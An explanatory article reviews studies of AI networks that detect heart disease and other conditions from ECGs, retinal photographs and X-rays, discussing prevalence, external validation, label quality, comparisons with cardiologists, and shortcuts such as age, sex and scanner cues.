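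Suppose a clinic records ECGs from 1,000 adults, of whom 30 have an EF of 35% or less. With a sensitivity of 86.3%, the network flags about 26 of the 30 and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 14.3% of the other 970, or about 139 people. Only about 16% of the roughly 165 people flagged therefore have an EF that low.

Such a test can still be useful. The clinic scans 165 people instead of 1,000 and finds 26 of the 30 weak hearts. For an individual patient, a positive result raises the chance of a weak heart from 3% to 16%, and a negative result lowers it to about 0.5%.

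The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the condition is. In the Mayo study, 7.8% of patients had a low EF, but these were people whose doctors had a reason to order tests. In a survey of ordinary adults in two Russian cities, the figure was 0.6%, far below the 3–6% estimate, perhaps because that estimate includes milder weakness. The table applies the Mayo sensitivity and specificity to all three rates.

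| Low EF per 1,000 people | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Russian survey) | 5 | 1 | 142 | 4% |
| 30 (the example above) | 26 | 4 | 139 | 16% |
| 78 (Mayo study) | 67 | 11 | 132 | 34% |

### False alarms that later proved right

The study counted it as an error when the network flagged a patient whose echocardiogram was normal. The Mayo researchers looked at what happened to these patients later. Among people whose EF was normal at the start, those the network had flagged developed a low EF at about four times the rate of those it had not (hazard ratio 4.1, confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0).

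The first label only described the heart at the time of the scan, so a later event can change whether a prediction counts as correct. If disease alters the heart's electrical activity before it weakens the pumping, a network could detect the change while the ultrasound still looks normal. A patient counted as a false alarm in 2010 would then turn out by 2014 to have been an early detection. The doctors who ordered the later scans could not have been reacting to the network, since the researchers ran it on old records.

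Even with this ratio, most of the false alarms may not have been early catches. If 2 in 100 cleared patients later developed a low EF, about 8 in 100 flagged ones would, and the other 92 would remain false alarms. The network may also have picked up traces of age, high blood pressure or an old heart attack, which raise the risk of later weakness without showing that it has begun. To tell early weakness from these risk factors, researchers would have to compare flagged and cleared patients with the same age and medical history.

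Either way, the finding partly supports claim D. These patients had already had an echocardiogram, the usual test for a weak heart, and the ECG result still separated those at higher risk from those at lower risk. The support is partial because a clinician also knows the rest of the chart.

A second hard label, recorded later, showed that some of the errors under the first label were not simply errors. Asking a panel of experts to judge the same ECGs could not have revealed this.

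### Other hospitals

The same network did much worse in the Russian survey. Attia and colleagues ran it unchanged on 4,277 people aged 35 to 69 in Arkhangelsk and Novosibirsk who had had both tests. The AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.82. At the original threshold, the network found only 7 of the 26 people with a low EF, a sensitivity of 26.9%. Its accuracy was 97.0%, while answering "no" for everyone would have scored 99.4%.

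Part of the problem was the threshold. These people were younger and healthier than the Mayo patients, and the network gave lower scores to them, including most of those with a low ejection fraction. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.256 to 0.0163, the network found 22 of the 26 cases, but it flagged 1,543 people in total, more than a third of the group, and only 1.4% of them had a low ejection fraction.

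Even with the new threshold, the network did worse than in the Mayo test. At almost the same sensitivity, it wrongly flagged 36% of the people with healthy hearts, compared with 14% at Mayo. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same 26 cases on which they reported its performance, which overstates that performance. With so few cases, these figures are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.75 to 0.90.

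In *Importance of external validation and subgroup analysis of artificial intelligence*, Yagi, Goto and colleagues (2022) investigated whether such a drop was inevitable. They trained the same network design separately on patients from each of four hospitals to detect an EF below 40%, then tested all four models at every hospital. Two of the models appeared to perform equally well at their own hospitals.

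| Hospital that supplied the training data | AUC on its own patients | AUC at the other three hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's, Boston | 0.913 | 0.905–0.915 |
| Keio University, Tokyo | 0.914 | 0.849–0.877 |

If the researchers had tested each network only on patients from its own hospital, they would have judged the two equally good. The Tokyo ECGs were not harder to read, since the Boston network scored 0.915 on them. The Tokyo network must have learned patterns that were less reliable elsewhere. Keio supplied fewer than half as many ECGs as the Brigham, which may have contributed. Yagi and colleagues could not identify the cause but suspect differences in how manufacturers' machines filter noise from the signal.

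The Boston network also did worse on some patients, with an AUC of 0.79 in people with left bundle branch block (a delay in the signal to the left ventricle) and 0.86 in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). Yagi and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because doctors would probably send patients with either finding for an ultrasound anyway.

At least one outside test has gone well. Tempus, an American health technology company, tested its own low-EF network on an independent group of patients. *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice*, by Hakim, Lee and colleagues, reports a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 83.0%, close to the Mayo figures. The results supported the network's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration.

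Hakim and colleagues also calculated the network's net benefit, a score that credits a test for each true case it finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. The network scored higher than "default screening approaches", which in this kind of analysis usually means scanning everyone or scanning no one. Neither approach involves a doctor choosing patients by judgement, so the Tempus study tests claim A but leaves claims B and D open.

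### How hard the label is

EF is an objective label for a network that reads ECGs, but it is less exact than a birth date. Someone has to mark the edges of the chamber on a blurry moving image, and the result depends on where they place the marks and on the formula that converts them into a volume.

Staff on the Russian survey calculated EF from each ultrasound examination with both the biplane method, which uses the outline of the chamber in two views, and the Teichholz formula, which estimates the chamber's volume from its width. The two sets of results agreed poorly, with an R-squared of 0.3. Attia and colleagues kept only the biplane figures, which cardiologists generally consider more accurate.

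That figure compares two formulas, not two readers. It also exaggerates the disagreement in one respect, because most people in the survey had an EF near the average of 56%, so errors of a few points were large compared with the real differences between them. Among patients whose EFs ranged from 20% to 70%, the same errors would matter much less.

Measurement errors matter most near the threshold. A patient with an EF of 36% counts as healthy and one with 34% as ill, although a second measurement could easily reverse the labels. Errors also matter more when the condition is rare. If they had pushed just 13 healthy Russians below 35%, half of the 26 cases would have been healthy people, whom no network could have identified except by luck. Attia and colleagues tried variations in how the EF was measured and found little effect on the network's performance, so measurement error is probably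 not the main reason for the drop.

The echocardiogram may also not be fully independent of the ECG. A cardiologist who measures EF in a hospital often knows why the patient was referred. Sometimes the reason is an abnormal ECG, and knowing this could bias a borderline measurement. The effect is likely to be small, but unlike random error, it would make a network look better than it is.

Studies also define "low" differently. Mayo's first study used a threshold of 35%, Yagi and colleagues used 40%, and Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* describes any EF below 50% as low. Networks with the same AUC may therefore be solving tasks of different difficulty, because an EF of 25% is presumably easier to detect than one of 45%.

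### Age and sex from the ECG

Age and sex are more reliable labels. Attia, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs*, used ECGs from almost 500,000 Mayo patients to develop one network for age and another for sex, and tested both on 275,056 other patients. They used one ECG per person. An ECG can identify someone, so if the same patient's ECGs appeared in both training and testing, a network might recognise the patient instead of estimating their age.

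The AUC for sex was 0.97, the same as Google's figure for retinal photographs, and the network was right for 90.4% of patients. No single standard ECG measurement had an AUC above 0.70. The network's score also indicated how reliable its prediction was. Accuracy rose to 94.3% when the researchers excluded the 10% of recordings with the most ambiguous scores, and to 96.8% when they excluded 20%.

The average error for age was 6.9 years, about twice the error from retinal photographs. But the Mayo patients' ages varied far more than the UK Biobank volunteers' ages, and the R-squared of 0.7 was only a little lower than the 0.74 that Google's network reached on the UK Biobank data. Like the retinal results, these results support claim A and have no direct use.

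The researchers then examined 100 patients who had ECGs spanning at least two decades. Those whose predicted age exceeded their real age by more than seven years were more likely to have a low EF, high blood pressure or coronary disease. One man had several heart attacks before 54, and his predicted age was well above his real age. He then received a heart from a 16-year-old donor, and his predicted age dropped to 50. After he lost weight and came off his blood pressure and diabetes drugs at 60, it fell below his real age.

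The case suggests that the network responds to the condition of the heart itself, because the transplant did not change the man's age. But he is only one patient, and the surgery and new medication involved in a transplant can also affect an ECG. The association with disease in the other patients is broader evidence, but those patients already had the illnesses.

### Doctors who receive the result

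An accurate network can still change nothing if doctors ignore it or already suspect the patients it flags. Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) tested the Mayo network in ordinary practice in the EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They randomly divided 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals into two groups, keeping each team together. The 181 clinicians in one group could see the network's results for their patients' ECGs, and the 177 in the other worked as usual.

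According to Physician's Weekly (2021), the trial included 22,641 adult patients, and access to the network's results increased the diagnosis of low EF. Clinicians in both groups had the patients' histories, symptoms and examinations, so the trial comes closer to testing claim D than a comparison of AUCs does.

EAGLE does not quite settle whether the AI's ability exceeds that of experts. An alert can help by telling the doctor something new or by prompting her to order a scan she might have ordered anyway. A simple reminder based on age and past heart attacks might also have raised the number of diagnoses, but EAGLE had no group that received one.

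A later trial offers some evidence against the second explanation. *Artificial intelligence may assist in early detection of decreased ejection fraction* (Balakumar and Chan, 2025) summarises a randomised study of hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. Access to an ECG network improved early detection of an EF of 50% or less without increasing the use of echocardiograms. Because the number of scans did not rise, the network seems to have helped doctors choose better whom to scan, rather than merely prompting them to scan more people. The trial took place at a single academic centre.

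The main result in both trials is the number of diagnoses. Finding more weak hearts should help patients because effective treatment exists, but neither result measures survival.

### EchoNext against cardiologists

The most direct comparison with doctors comes from EchoNext, a network built at NewYork-Presbyterian and Columbia University and described in *Nature* in July 2025. It looks for structural heart disease, a wider target than low EF that includes weak pumping, leaking or narrowed valves, thickened walls and high pressure in the lungs' arteries. The developers trained it on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,000 patients. Its inputs are the ECG trace and seven numbers, including the patient's age and sex.

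Thirteen cardiologists took part in the comparison, which covered 3,200 reviews of ECGs. They had the network's output for half of the reviews and worked without it for the other half. NewYork-Presbyterian gives the shares of structural heart problems that each identified:

| Reader | Structural heart problems identified |
|---|---|
| Cardiologists alone | 64% |
| Cardiologists with the network's output | 69% |
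| EchoNext alone | 77% |

This tests claim B against the right kind of standard, since the labels come from ultrasound and not from the 13 cardiologists. However, the announcement gives no false alarm rate. A reader who answered "yes" to every ECG would identify 100% of the problems, so identifying a higher share is better only if false alarms did not rise to match.

The cardiologists also do not normally read ECGs for this purpose. Pierre Elias, who led the project, says that medical schools taught his generation that nobody can detect structural heart disease from an ECG. The result therefore shows that the network beat doctors at a task for which they had little training. Elias makes the stronger claim, claim C, that EchoNext "detects diseases cardiologists can't from an ECG". The study did not test this, because nobody trained the cardiologists first.

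Another reason the study could not establish Claim D is that the cardiologists judged the ECGs without the medical history or physical examination they would have in a clinic, as ICNS in Spain notes in a summary.

The middle row of the table matters most to anyone who plans to have people check an AI system's work. Cardiologists would have scored 77% by copying the network's answer. They scored 69% with that answer in front of them, so they must often have overruled it when it was right. AJMC (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this "warrants further exploration". A doctor who cannot see what the network has picked up has no good way of knowing when to trust it. The researchers could tell that the doctors' corrections made the answers worse because they had echocardiograms to check against. If expert judgment had been the only standard, the corrected answers would have been treated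 as right.

The developers also ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who were having an ECG and had never had an echocardiogram, without showing the results to the patients' doctors. It marked 9% of the patients as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of this group had a first echocardiogram anyway, and almost three-quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for first echocardiograms.

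This result does bear on claim D. Doctors used everything they knew to decide whom to scan, yet among the people they referred, those with a high EchoNext score were much more likely to be ill than average. Some of the score's advantage may come from age, which the doctors also knew. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning the rest of the high-risk group might have found about 2,000 more cases. The estimate assumes that high-risk patients were equally likely to be ill whether or not a doctor had referred them for a scan.

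In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), who were outside the project, tested a smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients of a Boston hospital without retraining it. The AUC for any structural disease was 0.79, against 0.82 on the developers' own test set. For low EF it was 0.84 against 0.85, a much smaller drop than the Mayo network's in Russia. The patients in Boston were older and more of them were white, but they too had been referred for an ultrasound, and about half had structural disease.

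The loss was larger for some other conditions. For aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.78.

The network's probabilities were much too high even where it ranked patients well. On average it gave the Boston patients a 40% chance of a low EF, but only 16% had one. It also overestimated the risk for the developers' own patients, so the error came from the model, not the move to Boston. Otabor and colleagues largely corrected it by shifting all the scores based on the share of cases in the training data, without using any results from Boston. The shift keeps patients in the same order and so does not change the AUC, which means a good AUC does not guarantee accurate probabilities.

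*FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG* (Shryock, June 2026) reported that the US regulator had cleared EchoNext for six uses, including left-sided and right-sided heart failure and valve disease. Elias now runs Pathway Labs, which develops the tool. The company says it should be used to identify patients for an echocardiogram, not to replace one.

### The Imperial College model

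Researchers at Imperial College London presented a similar network at the European Society of Cardiology's 2026 congress in Munich. According to the Romanian outlet Digi24, relaying a report in *The Guardian*, the network reads an ECG in less than two seconds. In a study of 67,000 American patients, it identified up to 81% of those with heart failure and up to 90% of those with valve disease. The Austrian outlet Kosmo, in *KI erkennt Herzkrankheiten in nur zwei Sekunden*, adds that the underlying ECGs came from Brazil and the United States and that the results had not yet been peer reviewed.

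Ahmed El-Medany, who led the analysis, called the tool "superhuman AI", but the reported results support only claim A, which was checked on a large number of patients. The figures are sensitivities without specificities, so we cannot tell how many healthy people the network also flagged, and the phrase "up to" suggests that other figures were lower. Neither report mentions cardiologists reading the same ECGs, which claim B requires, or a comparison with what the patients' doctors already knew, which claim D requires.

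Sonya Babu-Narayan of the British Heart Foundation, which funded the study, was more careful. She said such tools will not detect everyone with heart disease but could quickly identify the patients most likely to have an abnormality. In Britain, where people can wait months for an echocardiogram, moving those patients to the front of the queue would be useful whether or not a trained cardiologist could learn to identify them from an electrocardiogram.

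## Predictions that run through age, sex or the camera

Age and sex correlate with many medical measurements and outcomes. Older people have higher blood pressure and more heart attacks, and men have far more testosterone than women. A network can estimate both age and sex from a retinal photograph or an ECG. A network trained to predict heart attacks may therefore learn to estimate age and little else, and its predictions will still beat chance because age predicts heart attacks. Checking those predictions against a hard label, such as a recorded heart attack, measures their accuracy but doesn't reveal how the network made them.

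In that case age is a proxy, a variable that the network infers from the image and uses to predict something else. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but comes from the camera, the hospital or the sampling rather than the patient's body. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A network that recognises the portable machine's images can predict who will die without using anything in the patients' lungs.

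Old people have more heart attacks than young people everywhere, so a network that relies on age will usually keep working at a new hospital. But the doctor already knows the patient's age, which undermines claim D. A network that relies on whether the image came from a portable machine may predict better than the patient's chart at the hospital where it was trained, then fail at one that uses portable machines for everybody. That undermines even claim A, because the network is not reading anything about the patient.

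### A test for proxies

Call the image X, the thing to predict Y, and the facts already known, such as age and sex, A. The image adds nothing beyond A if Y is independent of X once A is known:

P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | A)

If Y is a heart attack, this means that among 60-year-old women, photographs of those who will have one look no different from photographs of those who won't. Researchers can test a network by grouping patients with the same A and scoring its predictions within each group. A network that only recovers A predicts the same value for everyone in a group, so its AUC there is 0.5 and its R-squared is at most zero.

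In an invented example, 50 men average 17 units of some hormone and 50 women average 1. Each sex's average lies 8 units from the overall average of 9, which contributes 8² = 64 to the variance. If the variance within each sex is 16, the total variance is 80. A network that recognises sex perfectly and always guesses the average for that sex has an R-squared of 64/80 = 0.80 across the whole group, but zero among the women alone.

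A somewhat lower R-squared within the groups is only weak evidence that the network relied on age, sex or the camera, because people in the same group differ less from one another, which can itself lower R-squared. A fall to about zero is much harder to explain that way. The groups also have to be narrow, because in a group aged 40 to 60, a network can still gain by telling the 40-year-olds from the 60-year-olds. The result applies only to the network tested, since a better one might find something in the image that this one missed.

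Researchers can also predict Y from A alone and check whether adding the image improves the prediction. This doesn't require dividing the data into groups, but the comparison is reliable only if the formula uses A well.

### Testosterone and blood pressure in Qatar

Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, applied both methods to eye photographs from 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank, a health study similar to the UK Biobank. They averaged the network's predictions over four photographs of each person. It predicted age with an average error of 2.78 years and sex with an AUC of 0.97. It also seemed to predict testosterone, with an R-squared of 0.54.

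The researchers then trained new networks on women only and on men only. Because these networks had fewer examples to learn from, the researchers trained another on a random half of the mixed data for comparison. The table gives the R-squared of each.

| Predicted from the photographs | Everyone | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
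| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HbA1c | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Networks trained on only one sex had almost no ability to predict testosterone. The smaller training sets do not explain this, since a network trained on a mixed set of half the original size still scored 0.48, and the single-sex networks predicted age as well as before. The original network had distinguished men from women and predicted a typical testosterone level for each.

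Gerrits and colleagues also considered the reverse, that a network recognises sex by detecting testosterone. They think this less likely because the network predicts sex much more accurately than it predicts the hormone. The single-sex results also suggest this, because if testosterone caused the visible differences, a network should be able to tell men with high levels from men with low ones in the photographs.

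Blood pressure and HbA1c were at least partly predictable within each sex, but those predictions could still depend on age. The researchers could not sensibly train a network for each age group, so they tested the original network within four of them. For systolic pressure, the R-squared was 0.24, 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger groups and 0.04 in people over 50, against 0.40 overall. For HbA1c, it was −0.14 in the youngest group, worse than guessing that group's average, and 0.06 in the oldest. So some signal remained in the middle of the age range, but very little in the older people, who have most of the heart disease. Each group contained only 130 to 163 people, so these figures are rough.

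Predictions of testosterone easily passed the age test, scoring 0.45 or more in all four age groups, because every group contains both men and women, whose testosterone levels differ. This kind of test can detect only the proxies that researchers think to check.

Gerrits and colleagues also predicted the same quantities from age and sex with a simple linear formula. The network, which used four photographs of each participant, was more accurate than the formula for blood pressure, HbA1c, body mass index and total cholesterol, though the cholesterol result means little because the network's R-squared was no higher than 0.05. The formula was more accurate for testosterone and relative fat mass.

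The researchers conclude that the retina holds "unique information" about blood pressure, HbA1c and fat mass. This is plausible for blood pressure and HbA1c, but a linear formula is a weak baseline. If blood pressure rises nonlinearly with age, or faster in women than in men, a network that had inferred only age and sex could outperform the formula by learning those patterns.

### Heart risk when age is already known

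In the Google study, the patient's age predicted heart attacks almost as well as the photograph did. More recent studies are larger and adjust for more of the information a doctor has.

Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, trained a network on UK Biobank photographs to predict the American Heart Association's score for heart health. The score averages marks for diet, exercise, smoking, sleep, weight, cholesterol, blood sugar and blood pressure, and does not include age. The researchers then followed about 24,600 other participants without heart disease for around 12 years, and 2,428 of them developed it.

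| Adjusted for | Change in rate of heart disease per standard deviation of the retinal score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% lower |
| Age, sex, income, ethnicity, education and alcohol | 14% lower |
| The same, plus the measured heart-health score | 10% lower |

Adjusting for age, sex and social circumstances removed about two thirds of the association, measured on a logarithmic scale. The network was trained without age labels, but blood pressure and blood sugar tend to worsen with age, so signs of age helped it predict the score. Participants with high and low retinal scores differed markedly in age.

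A real association remained, but it was too small to help much in ranking people by risk. Zhao and colleagues measured ranking with the C-index, a version of the AUC for events that happen at different times. A model with the measured heart-health score reached 0.709, one with the retinal score reached 0.703, and one with both reached 0.711. All three also included age, sex and the social facts. The researchers do not report how well a model with only those facts performs, so the first two models may have scored similarly mostly because they share them.

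Thakur, Seo and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a network's accuracy within groups in *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories*. They tested Mediwhale's retinal software on 49,611 UK Biobank participants, of whom 7.0% had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. QRISK3, the risk calculator that British doctors use, includes age and sex among its inputs. The software and QRISK3 ranked people by risk about equally well, with C-indices of 0.64 and 0.65.

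Thakur and colleagues divided the participants into bands by QRISK3 result and, within each band, compared those the software called high-risk with the rest. The high-risk group had more events in every band, by 3.4 percentage points where QRISK3 was below 7.5%, 4.1 where it was between 7.5% and 10%, and 5.0 above that. The lowest band is wide enough to include people of very different ages, so the software could have been picking out the older ones. The middle band is narrow, so its result is better evidence that the photograph adds information beyond QRISK3. *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)* summarises an earlier analysis of about 48,000 UK Biobank participants, which adjusted for QRISK3 and still found a link between the software's result and events (hazard ratio 1.41), with a small improvement in ranking people by risk.

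Four of the seven researchers work for Mediwhale, but they describe the added clinical value as modest. In the middle band, 9.8% of the high-risk group had an event, which is still below the 10% at which British guidelines recommend a statin.

*Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* (Syed, Trucco and colleagues, 2025) compared a network with an American risk calculator in 1,241 Scottish patients with diabetes. Each had an AUC of 0.697, and their scores were strongly correlated (0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation). After adjustment for the calculator's score, patients with higher retinal risk still had more cardiovascular events, though the link was weaker. The abstract also reports an AUC of 0.728 for a model that combined the photograph, the calculator and a genetic score, but the gain over the calculator could have come from the genetic score.

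These studies agree fairly well that most of the information a retinal network provides for predicting heart disease is already in the patient's chart, including age, but a small part is not.

### Age in the electrocardiogram

Networks can also estimate age from ECGs. In *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence–Derived Heart Age with Chronological Age*, a network predicted age in people without heart disease with an average error of 5.0 years and an R-squared of 0.78. Any disease that becomes more common with age is therefore partly predictable from an ECG, even if the disease itself does not change the ECG.

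*External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* reports a test at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul of a network that looks for aortic stenosis, a valve disease that EchoNext also looks for. Sensitivity and specificity both rose with age. This is evidence that the network was not just inferring age from the electrocardiogram, because it would then flag more old people whether or not they were ill, and specificity would fall as sensitivity rose. The network still produced more false alarms among women than among men of the same age.

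*Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation Risk Through the Integration of Genetic Information* added the ECG to a clinical score for atrial fibrillation that already counts age. After adjustment for that score and a genetic one, each standard deviation by which the age predicted from a person's ECG exceeded their real age was associated with a 37% higher rate of new cases. An ECG that looked like the other sex's made no detectable difference (4%, easily within chance).

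### Race from chest X-rays

Shortcuts are harder to test for than age or sex because researchers often do not know what to look for. The most disputed case is a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe nobody can tell from an X-ray. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

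The team then tried to explain the result away:

- Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses on record with 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65.
- Black patients have denser bones on average, but removing the information about bone density from the images left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.
- Networks trained on pictures from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still worked.
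- One ninth of the picture was usually enough. Performance stayed above chance even when the researchers shrank the images to a grid of 4 by 4 pixels.

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the networks do not depend on proxies or on differences in how hospitals take the pictures, but later work makes the second claim doubtful. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites Lotter (2024), who found that technical settings, such as the direction from which the machine takes the picture, contribute a great deal to the prediction of race. Sixteen grey squares are too few to show a collarbone but still show how bright the picture is, which the machine's settings affect. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the cue lies in the mix of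 grey levels rather than in anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen report that race could be predicted from a count of the grey levels alone.

The direction of the X-ray beam differs slightly between racial groups. In one set of chest X-rays described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the beam passed from front to back in 75.9% of images of White patients and 68.9% of images of Black patients. Guessing race from direction alone would give an AUC of about 0.54, so direction by itself cannot explain how well the network predicted race in those images. A panel that studied what the network responded to noted brighter bones and lower collarbones in images that the network scored as more likely to show a Black patient. The apparent height of the collarbones depends partly on how the patient stands and on the angle of the beam, not only on anatomy.

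*RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, goes further and attributes the prediction of race largely to causes outside the body. Such a system will tend to find differences that people have words for, such as posture or equipment, so it is poorly suited to ruling out others. The evidence fits a mixture of causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

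A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose disease from chest X-rays, froze it, and tested how well a small added layer could predict race from its internal values. The AUC was 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues got by training for race directly. On X-rays from another hospital it was 0.62. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced this to 0.59 and hardly changed the diagnoses. Blacking out everything except the lungs reduced it to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis at the other hospital from 0.74 to 0.70.

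Lotter's work suggests that the settings can still do harm. According to *RadDiff*'s description of that work, the settings make the X-rays of some groups look less abnormal, so networks miss disease in those patients. Lotter found that correcting for the settings reduced the problem.

### Hip fractures and refried beans

In a study of hip fractures, the network's apparent skill disappeared. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They trained networks to predict fractures and 19 other variables, including facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures, and the networks predicted all 20 better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

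The AUC for fracture was 0.78. To find out how much of this came from the bone, the researchers drew new test sets that matched patients with and without fractures on more and more characteristics.

| How the researchers chose patients without fractures | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched also on scanner, department, priority and other hospital facts | 0.52 |

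In the last group, the network did no better than chance, although fractures are visible on many of these X-rays. Hospital procedure data alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction. The network had learned to recognise the circumstances in which doctors X-ray people who have probably broken a hip.

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, though they had fewer variables to match on. Still, the contrast shows that a network can learn the fracture itself, and that an ordinary test set does not reveal whether it has.

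Doctors who use a network of the first kind also risk counting the same evidence twice. An 85-year-old who has just fallen is likely to have a broken hip. If the network predicts a fracture because the image looks like that of an old person who has fallen, a doctor who treats the prediction as independent evidence will be too confident. When Badgeley and colleagues simulated this, a model that combined the facts about the patient with the network's finished answer had an AUC of 0.84, while one that learned from the facts and the image together had 0.86.

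In a 2024 study led from Dartmouth Health, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people abstained from beer or from refried beans, which an X-ray should not show. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks did this with "surprising" accuracy but gives no figure. The networks could also tell the year in which someone took the X-ray. When the researchers blocked one cue, the networks learned another they had not used before.

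The predictions probably depend on where the patient had the X-ray. In an earlier study of the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinic from the X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and the clinics' patients differed in background and in how their knees fared. If 70% of patients at one clinic eat refried beans and 30% do at another of the same size, a network that can only recognise the clinic can still predict who eats beans with 70% accuracy.

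### What the checks can miss

Researchers usually check for shortcuts by testing a network at an outside hospital, and this has exposed several. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* mentions networks for COVID-19 and pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from. But the test cannot detect a shortcut that works at many hospitals, such as recognising the portable machines used for the sickest patients, and a network that relies on a proxy like age passes easily. Performance can also drop for reasons other than a shortcut. The Mayo Clinic's network did worse in Russia partly because its threshold did not suit healthier people.

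Researchers sometimes advise hospitals with enough data to train models on their own patients, as MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports. That can give good results locally, but nobody finds out whether the network depends on the hospital's imaging machines until one is replaced.

Matching patients controls only for factors that someone has recorded. In the hip study, matching on age and sex made almost no difference, and a team without the scanner and priority records would have concluded that the network detected fractures. Matching can also hide a real ability if researchers match on a consequence of the disease. For example, a weak heart can cause breathlessness, so comparing only equally breathless patients removes some of the difference researchers hoped to detect.

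Blurring, cropping or masking an image helps to locate the cue a network uses, but the results can have several explanations. A network that still works on a badly degraded image may be using a faint signal from the body spread across the whole image, or it may depend on the brightness set by the machine. If it fails, that may be because it never saw such images in training. The outline of a mask around the lungs also shows their shape. A mask's sharp edges can themselves become a cue, so Sutariya and Petersen preferred a rectangular crop.

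Comparing an image model with a baseline built from age, sex and other known facts shows whether the model is only using the image as a proxy for those facts. But a model can beat that baseline by detecting which scanner a hospital chose, since that choice can predict illness better than age and sex do. In a study of tens of thousands of people, even a gain of 0.001 in the C-index can be statistically significant, as it was for Zhao and colleagues.

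Researchers can adapt the bean experiment into a further check with little extra work, by training the same network on the same images to predict something the images cannot plausibly show. If the network succeeds, they should not put much trust in its other successes on those images, but a failure rules out only the shortcuts that correlate with that trait.

### When the proxy is a bodily signal

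A prediction that tracks age can still rest on a real measurement of the body. The network is not given a birth date. It detects the effects of ageing on vessels or on the heart's electrical activity, and these differ between people born in the same year. If damage to the vessels builds up with age and also causes heart attacks, a network that measures the damage will produce a score that tracks age. Adjusting for age then removes part of that measurement along with information already in the patient's chart.

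The ECG evidence supports this reply. *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk* reports on SHIP, a population study that followed people for 21 years. Those whose ECG looked older than they were died at a 41% higher rate, and those whose ECG looked younger at a 36% lower rate. Two earlier studies, including the long-running Framingham study in the United States, found similar results. Together with the atrial fibrillation result and the retinal age gap, this is good evidence that the errors in predicted age partly measure the state of the body.

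The reply is weaker for sex. Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Electrocardiographic sex index* that medicine loses information by recording sex as one of two values, because its effects on the body vary by degree. They propose a continuous measure taken from the ECG. The signal seems robust. In *Oral Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues trained a network on American ECGs to predict sex, and it reached an AUC of 0.92 on British ECGs and 0.89 on Brazilian ones. But the signal has not yet predicted much. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiographic 'sex discrepancy' as a predictor of atrial fibrillation recurrence* discusses a study of whether atrial fibrillation returns after treatment. In that study, the sex score of women's ECGs had a C-index of about 0.535, barely above chance.

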